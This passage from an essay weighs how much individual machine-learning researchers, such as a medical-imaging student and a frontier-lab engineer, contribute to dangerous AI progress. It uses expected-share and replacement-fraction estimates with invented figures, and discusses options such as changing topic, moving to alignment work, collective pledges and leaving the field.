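Four of the twelve components, including all of those from before 2019, began as work on translation or images. At the time, their inventors could have sincerely said that they were not working on general AI. The more recent components come almost entirely from people who wanted better language models or faster training, and who would have a harder time saying so. It may now be easier to tell which research will matter, or ideas from other specialities may take longer to spread, so that those from the 2020s have not had time to appear in the table. Muon, for example, uses a mathematical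 trick that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983.

Methods developed for medical images have also spread to other uses. In 2015 researchers at the University of Freiburg published U-Net, a network for outlining cells and other structures in biomedical images. Engineers later used it as the core of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. A doctoral student who outlines liver tumours works on much the same problem as U-Net's inventors did. People don't usually fear that image generators will cause a catastrophe, but this use of U-Net was hardly obvious in 2015.

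Tracing successes backwards makes research look more consequential than it is, because it leaves out the work that led nowhere. For every U-Net, there are many medical-imaging methods that nobody outside the speciality has ever used. The student needs to count those too when she judges what her project is likely to contribute.

### The expected share of a paper

A paper's expected share is the fraction of progress towards dangerous systems that it can be expected to contribute, judged before anyone knows its results. It equals the chance that the paper matters multiplied by the fraction it would contribute if it did.

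Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers, and ten of them each account for a tenth of its progress. If nobody can tell in advance which ten, every paper has a 1% chance of being one of them, so its expected share of the progress is 1% of a tenth, or 0.1%.

If all 1,000 papers contribute equally, each one's share of the progress is also 0.1%. The expected share is the same however many papers matter. If only two did, each author would have a 0.2% chance of supplying half the progress, and the expected share would still be 0.1%.

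Defenders of the field are right that most papers contribute nothing, but this doesn't mean, as they often argue, that most researchers have little to answer for. In the first example, 990 of the 1,000 papers contribute nothing. Before anyone knows which papers will matter, though, each author's expected share is the same as if all 1,000 contributed equally, because the few that matter contribute so much more.

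A researcher's expected share is smaller if she has evidence that her own kind of work succeeds less often than average. If papers on her topic succeed a tenth as often as the average paper, her chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1%, and her expected share from 0.1% to 0.01%. So the student can appeal to the low success rate of liver imaging, if she has reason to believe it is low, but the low success rate of the whole field doesn't help her case.

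By the same reasoning, research on the transformer itself is more likely to reach the most capable systems. Zhao and colleagues' retest found between one and six useful changes in 19, or roughly 5% to 32%, depending on how strictly one defines "useful". They put the figure for Narang's earlier test at about five in more than 40, or around 12%. If 1% of all machine-learning papers are useful, a proposed change to the transformer is 5 to 32 times as likely to be useful as the average paper. The comparison is rough, since neither team chose its changes at random and an idea can help in a retest without any company adopting it.

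The papers that matter also contribute very unequally. Suppose, borrowing Gundlach and colleagues' percentages, that one of the 1,000 papers supplies 72% of the progress, a second supplies 16%, and eight others supply 1.5% each. A researcher's expected share is still 0.1% on average, but most of that comes from the 1-in-1,000 chance that she wrote the paper supplying 72%. If she were certain she hadn't written it, her expected share would drop to about 0.028%, because she and 998 colleagues would share the other 28%.

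A researcher who makes small refinements to an existing method may reasonably feel sure that she isn't inventing the next transformer. She should be somewhat less sure, because a very large improvement can look modest in a small experiment. Even if she is right, she would still have more than a quarter of the average share.

All these figures are calculated as if published papers supplied all the progress, which overstates their role. Algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over roughly the same period in which companies increased the computing power they used about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 38% of the combined increase. If published papers supplied all of that 38%, the average expected share would fall from 0.1% to 0.038%, and it would fall further if companies made some of the improvements in secret. This split is rough because the largest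 algorithmic gains depend on having more computing power.

The average share also depends on how many papers are counted. With 100,000 papers instead of 1,000, it would be 0.001% instead of 0.1%. Adding many AI-written papers that nobody reads would lower the average further without making any serious researcher's work safer. A researcher should compare her paper with others that have a similar chance of mattering, not with everything on arXiv.

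Expected share also measures credit, not delay, so it ignores the chance that another team would soon have published the same idea.

### Contributions that never appear in a model

Research can help build a dangerous system without supplying any of its parts. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can help in this way. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how measures of AI progress become targets for further improvement. A company that can score each version of its model on a benchmark learns which changes to keep.

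Even people who worry about AI can contribute in this way. DeepSeek reports its model's scores on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Researchers at New York University and elsewhere wrote them partly to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. DeepSeek also reports scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety helped to create. The center is best known for a 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI. Both tests help outsiders see how capable AI is becoming, but they also help companies improve it. Companies could have written their own tests, though, so these two may not have sped up development much.

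Research also reaches the most capable systems through shared software. DeepSeek's engineers wrote many of their fastest programs in TileLang, a free language for programming AI chips, and rely on PyTorch, which much of the field uses. If the student fixes a fault in PyTorch that was slowing down her scans, she may also speed up training at a company she has never dealt with. DeepSeek has also given away software of its own, including a program that runs one part of its models 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong alternatives.

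Professors also train people. If one in 20 doctoral graduates in machine learning goes to a frontier laboratory, a professor who supervises 20 students over a career can expect to send one there, even if nobody uses her papers. That graduate might do more for the laboratory's models than all of the professor's research. But the laboratory would probably otherwise have hired someone almost as good from another university.

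Even the retests are a contribution, because Zhao and colleagues have told every company which changes are probably not worth trying and saved each one from having to test them itself.

A list of a model's components leaves out indirect contributions such as bug fixes and lectures, so few papers are quite as inconsequential as the list suggests. Suppose that ten of 1,000 papers supply 90% of the progress directly, and the other 990 supply the remaining 10% indirectly, in equal parts. A paper whose method no company ever uses would still account for about 0.01% of the progress, a tenth of the 0.1% average. The 10% is invented, and the true figure is very hard to estimate because nobody records which bug fix or lecture helped whom.

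### When AI systems test the ideas

Published ideas often go unused because nobody has time to try them. Zhao and colleagues needed about 16 hours on a machine with eight AI chips to test one change to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Testing all 19 changes would have taken one such machine less than two weeks. Computing time was probably less scarce than people who could read each paper, rebuild the method and work out why it had failed. Nicholas Joseph's team at Anthropic already uses AI models to help design and analyse experiments.

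Suppose 1,000 papers contain 20 useful ideas, and a laboratory's staff can try only 100 papers, picked at random. On average, they find two of the ideas. If AI systems test all 1,000 papers, the laboratory finds all 20, and the chance that any one paper is useful to it rises from 0.2% to 2%.

A paper's expected share of the progress stays the same. Before, it had a 0.2% chance of supplying half the progress, and now it has a 2% chance of supplying a twentieth. Both come to 0.1%. But if the ideas are equally valuable and their gains add up, there is now ten times as much progress, so each paper's expected contribution is ten times as large in absolute terms, which a researcher who looked only at her share would miss.

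Engineers tend to read papers from well-known groups and on familiar topics. Obscure work has therefore been safer than its quality alone would suggest, and AI systems that read everything would remove much of that protection. If a student develops a method for one kind of data and it would help with others, an AI system might discover this even if she never mentions it.

Testing more ideas may still help less than the example implies. Tests that need little computing power use small models, and Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking of successful changes at 1.2 billion parameters did little to predict their ranking at 3 billion. An automated search that discarded everything unimpressive at small scale could easily miss the most important ideas. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), past algorithmic improvements have also mostly favoured very large models,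 so even a sudden leap in the quality of algorithms may not have its full effect until companies have enough computing power to use them.

AI systems could also make published research matter less. A system that can rebuild and test every published method may be able to devise many of the same methods itself. The student's paper would then make little difference to a frontier laboratory even if her idea was useful, because the laboratory's own models would soon have found it anyway.

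## Should a researcher change their work?

Whether or not AI systems will soon find the same ideas by themselves, a researcher has to decide what to work on this year. She can get a rough idea of the stakes by multiplying three numbers:

reduction in the risk of catastrophe if she stops = S × (1 − r) × R

S is her expected share of the field's progress towards dangerous systems, r is the replacement fraction, and R is how much the field's progress adds to the probability of a catastrophe.

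### Two researchers

Suppose the doctoral student who outlines liver tumours has an expected share of 0.00001 of the field's progress, which is the average if 100,000 papers account for all of it. Suppose also that others would supply 80% of her contribution if she stopped, and that the field's progress adds five percentage points to the risk. Her stopping would then lower the risk by 0.00001 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 10 million. If every catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, that would prevent 800 deaths on average. These inputs are invented, like all the others in the table.

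| Researcher | S | r | R | Fall in risk if she stops | Deaths avoided on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.00001 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Student whose method works only on livers | 0.0000001 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| Engineer at a frontier laboratory | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5 in 10 million | 4,000 |

The engineer contributes ten times as much as the student, but if she stops, the risk falls only five times as much, because her employer can replace more of her work.

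The average of 800 deaths reflects a 1-in-10-million chance that the student's decision makes the difference between extinction and survival, not a prediction that 800 people will die because of her thesis on livers. The average falls to 8 if she finds that her method is useful only for livers, which she could test in a few weeks.

### Counting the benefits

If the student's program helps radiologists, stopping would also lead to some patients' deaths. The replacement fraction applies here too, so if the program would save 4,000 patients over the years that hospitals use it, others would supply 80% of that benefit without her. The remaining 800 patients would die, which cancels out the 800 lives she would save by reducing the risk of catastrophe. If her method works only on livers, it needs to save just 40 patients for the two effects to cancel out.

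The engineer's case is harder because the benefits of her work come mostly from the same advanced AI that creates the danger. Suppose the field needs ten more years to build it. If she stopped, the field would lose her irreplaceable contribution, one part in 100,000 of the progress, and advanced AI would arrive about 53 minutes later. If advanced AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, this delay would lead to 6,000 deaths, more than the 4,000 she would prevent by stopping. If it would prevent half of them, the delay would lead to 3,000 deaths, and stopping would save lives on balance.

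In this example, S and r affect the good and the harm equally, so whether the engineer should stop depends on whether faster progress is good or bad on balance.

The formula also assumes that delay makes AI safer. Spreading five percentage points of risk over ten years of progress implies that each year of delay removes half a point. If each year removed a full point, the engineer's figure would double to 8,000 deaths, and it would fall to zero if people wasted the extra time.

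### How much to trust the answer

Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of ten. Someone could reasonably put the student's expected share anywhere between 0.0000001 and 0.0001, the part that others would not replace between 2% and 50%, and the risk from the field between 0.5% and 20%. The lowest values give less than 0.1 expected deaths and the highest give 80,000. She can't safely ignore the high end, because even a 1% chance that 80,000 is right adds 800 to the average.

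People who calculate the value of safety research have the same problem. A forum post from April 2026, *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, estimates 830 years of life saved per researcher with cautious inputs and 5 million with middling ones. Most of that gap comes from a guess about how much the whole field will reduce the risk of extinction. The cautious estimate is based on a 1% chance of a 1% reduction, and the middling estimate on a 50% chance of a 5% reduction.

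Some ethicists would reject the calculation even if the inputs were exact. Anyone who puts consent first, as the field's accusers do, would not let the engineer weigh future cures against the danger at all. Others object that what matters morally is how strong a complaint any one person has, not the total of tiny risks across billions of people. The student exposes each person to an extra risk of 1 in 10 million, less than many car journeys do, so nobody has much of a complaint against her. But if everyone in the field reasons like this, everyone alive still ends up with the full five points of risk. Bernard Williams's objection about George the chemist also applies to calculations like this.

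The first objection makes it harder to justify carrying on, and the second makes it easier. The sum is probably most useful for comparing two projects the same person could take on, since a wrong guess about R affects both equally.

### Assessing the project

The easiest option is to find out more about the work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a sheet of 15 questions for authors to answer about how their paper affects existential risk. Eight cover how the work might make advanced AI safer, six cover whether it improves safety more than general capabilities, and the last is for anything else. The tenth is the most useful outside safety research, because authors must name a way in which their work "hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks".

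Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in some sheets as examples, including one for a collection of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. Under the tenth question, they admitted that the team had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently, which helps capabilities research. They thought this mattered little because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. This replacement argument is quite convincing when the alternatives already exist.

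The sheet is a poor fit for the student. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed it for safety papers, so its first question is how the work is intended to reduce existential risk, and her work isn't intended to do that. Another question is whether the work helps with any of 19 goals, including classification and efficiency. Nearly everyone in machine learning would have to answer yes, so her answer would not distinguish her from the engineer.

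For a while, researchers could win money for this kind of analysis. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), the organisers offered $50,000 in prizes to authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk. Completed sheets appear in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) and *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023). One of the last seems to be in *HarmBench* (2024), which Mazeika co-wrote. The practice does not appear to have spread much further.

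One critic compared the sheet to the safety questionnaires that psychology students rush through before a deadline. The critic was unconvinced by the forecasting paper's claim that better forecasts would improve institutions' decisions and so reduce the risk of conflict. Almost any paper could help in such a roundabout way. A defender who worked for Hendrycks replied that without a sheet, authors would make the same claims in conversation, where nobody could hold them to a specific version. This is a good reason to publish the answers, though publishing them only helps if somebody reads and challenges them.

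The broader question on the NeurIPS checklist has lasted longer. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to be safe, answers it by listing misuse, excessive refusals and a false sense of security among the possible harms. It lists lower computing costs as a benefit, which is reasonable for safety training, but someone worried about acceleration would also want to know whether the savings apply to other training.

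A researcher can also do without a form. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, recommends writing "if-then statements" in advance. For example, he supports releasing models openly as long as they can't easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. The student might write that if her method beats the standard one on two tasks outside medicine, she will consult someone who knows how frontier models are trained before she publishes. On an unfinished web page, *AI Stance*, another researcher urges colleagues to publish their reasons for doing their work and the good and harm they expect from it. This makes sense for nearly all researchers, since it takes an afternoon and doesn't commit them to stopping their work.

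### Changing what to release

When the danger comes mainly from a finished product, such as a trained model or a program that breaks into computers, its makers can limit who gets it. NeurIPS (2022) suggested controlling access to models, publishing defences along with attacks, and monitoring for misuse. These measures suit researchers who worry about misuse and whose results are hard to reproduce without the model or program.

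They help much less against acceleration. A frontier laboratory that reads about a better training method can write its own code, so the student would have to withhold the idea, not just the program. Other hospitals then couldn't use the idea, and colleagues couldn't check it for mistakes. She could instead publish only the part about livers, and show the general part to a few people who can judge how much it would help a large model.

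### Changing topic

A change of topic can remove most of the risk without ending a career. If the student drops her general training method and concentrates on the shape of livers, her expected share might fall from 0.00001 to 0.0000001. By the figures in the table, this would avoid 792 deaths, compared with 800 if she stopped altogether, and patients may still benefit. Changing topic makes most sense for people who have a safer question available and have not yet spent years on the old one.

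Nicholas Carlini stayed in his field but changed what he works on. Two or three years before the talk his essay is based on, he spent almost all his time on established problems in the security of machine learning, such as images altered slightly to fool a classifier. By 2025 he was spending about half of it on risks he would once have called science fiction. He measures how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, and looks for ways to stop people from tricking models into helping them make biological weapons.

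Carlini works at Anthropic and acknowledges that he would profit if language models succeed. He wrote that he would not work there if he thought the models were definitely harmful on balance, and he believes he would quit if he came to think their harms outweighed their benefits. He doesn't claim to know whether they do. He works on the models because he thinks there is a good chance they will be very valuable, and he says he doesn't want to resemble the scientists who improved cigarettes in the 1950s.

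His own change of research was easier than the one he asks others to make. He had always studied how systems fail, and his new work uses the same skills, but he was urging people who make language models more capable to move to safety. He grants that not everyone can do every kind of research, and says he wouldn't know how to do useful research on models that pursue harmful goals of their own.

Carlini also distinguishes between researchers who helped make the problem and those who did not. After an earlier talk, a cryptographer asked why he should work on AI safety when cryptographers had not made the problem and he just wanted to do his proofs. Carlini had no great counterargument. But he told an audience of language-model researchers, "You made the problem, it's your job to fix it." The student is somewhere between the two groups, because she did not build language models but may be improving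 a method that their builders could use.

### Moving to alignment research

A researcher who moves to safety now joins a much larger field than in 2020. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of papers accepted at the conferences it covers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Carlini classed 10% to 20% of the papers at one language-model conference as safety work, depending on how generously he counted, and about 80% as work on making models better. One more safety researcher therefore probably adds less than in 2020, but safety is still a small part of machine-learning research.

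Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the field mostly lacks people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question and choose which questions matter. AI is rapidly taking over the technical work of answering them. If so, moving into alignment research makes most sense for senior researchers with good judgement and for frontier engineers who know how large models behave. It makes less sense for a student who would mainly run other people's experiments, although many people acquire judgement that way.

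Suppose the student and the engineer could both take the same alignment job at a frontier laboratory. The job's side effects on capabilities have an expected share of 0.00005 and a replacement fraction of 0.9, so by the earlier formula they cause 2,000 deaths on average. This is half the harm of the engineer's present job, so moving would reduce the danger even if her safety research achieved nothing. The student's present work causes 800 deaths, so moving would add 1,200, and her safety research would have to save more lives than that on average to make the move worthwhile. People disagree about whether alignment research really has side effects of this kind.

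### Does alignment research advance capabilities?

Hendrycks and Mazeika used the term "capabilities externalities" for improvements in general ability that are a side effect of safety work. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences can make a model more intelligent as well as better behaved. *What just happened?*, a forum essay, goes further, arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing frontier AI over the past decade and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result.

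Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, thought this kind of side effect was a small part of total progress, partly because other people would increasingly have done the same work anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes and disputes this view. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and there was little commercial pressure, so a valuable idea could easily have gone unused for longer. The replacement fraction may have been low when RLHF was new and may be high now that companies compete to improve their models. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that side effects on general ability now matter little because companies are already trying so hard to improve it.

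The same post argues that work can improve one ability without improving the rest. Someone could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu, a rare language of Japan, without making it much better at debating ethics in English. Similarly, Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate image classifiers also tended to be better at detecting unusual images, but that a separate method improved detection without substantially improving accuracy. They therefore recommend that safety researchers measure both and show that safety improved more than it would have by default.

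This is difficult to show with many safety tests. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capabilities and with the computing power used in training. A larger model may therefore score better without anyone having worked on safety, in which case the researcher who reports the score deserves little credit for it. The correlation does not mean that safety research made the models more capable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) concluded that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, such as following their developers' written rules, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs illustrate the author's intuitions rather than data.

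Some safety researchers want their work to make models more capable as well. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, said in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) that without widespread international regulation, safety techniques should be "so good that everyone would want to use them" because they make models better, as RLHF did. A company may well refuse a technique that makes its model safer but worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet reflects the same difficulty, because a method loses credit if it reduces a model's capabilities too much and also if it increases them at all. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes a plan to use interpretability to shape models during development, not just to inspect them afterwards. If such methods can instil values, they can presumably help instil skills too.

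Alignment research could also increase the danger without making any model more capable. Stephen Casper, who is about to become a professor of public policy at Harvard, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he would probably press a button to halt research on aligning superhuman systems with their creators' goals. He relies on the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who argued that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use because people would run them more. If a safety method halves the risk from each use of a powerful system but leads companies to use such systems three times as often, the total risk rises by half.

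Casper makes an exception for his own kind of research, which removes dangerous abilities from models, because its purpose is to make systems less capable in chosen areas. But his argument seems to apply here too. If developers can reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a model, they may release more models, including more powerful ones. Whether the paradox applies to AI at all depends on how strongly companies respond to lower risk, and Casper gave no measurement of that.

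Methods that make a model obey its developer also help a developer with bad intentions. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments and companies can use alignment methods for censorship, but it opposes halting alignment research because badly aligned models already harm people and more autonomous ones could do far more harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the effect of alignment methods on misuse as an empirical question and recommends that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of it. It also proposes looking for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone finer control over a model's behaviour.

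The dispute is much easier to settle for a single project than for alignment research as a whole. Studying an old, small model is unlikely to speed up a frontier laboratory much, but a better way of learning from human preferences could well do so. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the view that much important safety work needs only theory or models as old as GPT-2. A researcher who accepts that view can avoid most of the risk of speeding up AI by choosing such work. One who thinks safety research needs frontier models has to accept some acceleration, and should be able to explain the safety gain and why others would not have achieved it.

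### Committing with others

The engineer may think the field should slow down but see no point in stopping alone, so the conditional pledge suits her. If a group stopped together and the replacement fraction fell from 0.9 to 0.25, her part in the reduction would rise from 4,000 deaths to 30,000. The pledge would achieve much less for the student, because companies don't depend on people who outline livers.

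### Leaving

Leaving makes most sense for people who have rare skills, have no safer project available to them and can afford to lose the income. It also makes sense for those who think that taking part in a dangerous enterprise is wrong in itself, even if their own contribution is small.

Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in images, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. His concern was misuse rather than extinction. He wrote that he loved the work but that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reported that he made the announcement during a discussion of the new NeurIPS requirement for impact statements. He had already been uneasy about who would use YOLO. The Decoder's *Well-known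 AI researcher quits* quotes sarcastic remarks about military funding and companies that collect personal data from his paper on the program's third version.

*Code No Evil* reported that Redmon thought computer vision had "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". The longer passage in Torkington (2020), in *Four short links*, shows that he was talking only about facial recognition.

Other researchers continued YOLO after Redmon left and had reached version 12 by 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *You Only Look Once*. The replacement fraction may therefore have been high, but nobody can say how much sooner the improvements would have come with his help.

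At a workshop on AI and peace, Redmon (2026) presented *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, which sets out ideas he developed after leaving AI research. He has returned to computer vision and now works at Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, on models that interpret satellite data for environmental and humanitarian groups. Armies are interested in satellite images too, so his work is still dual-use, but he now has much more say in whom he builds for.
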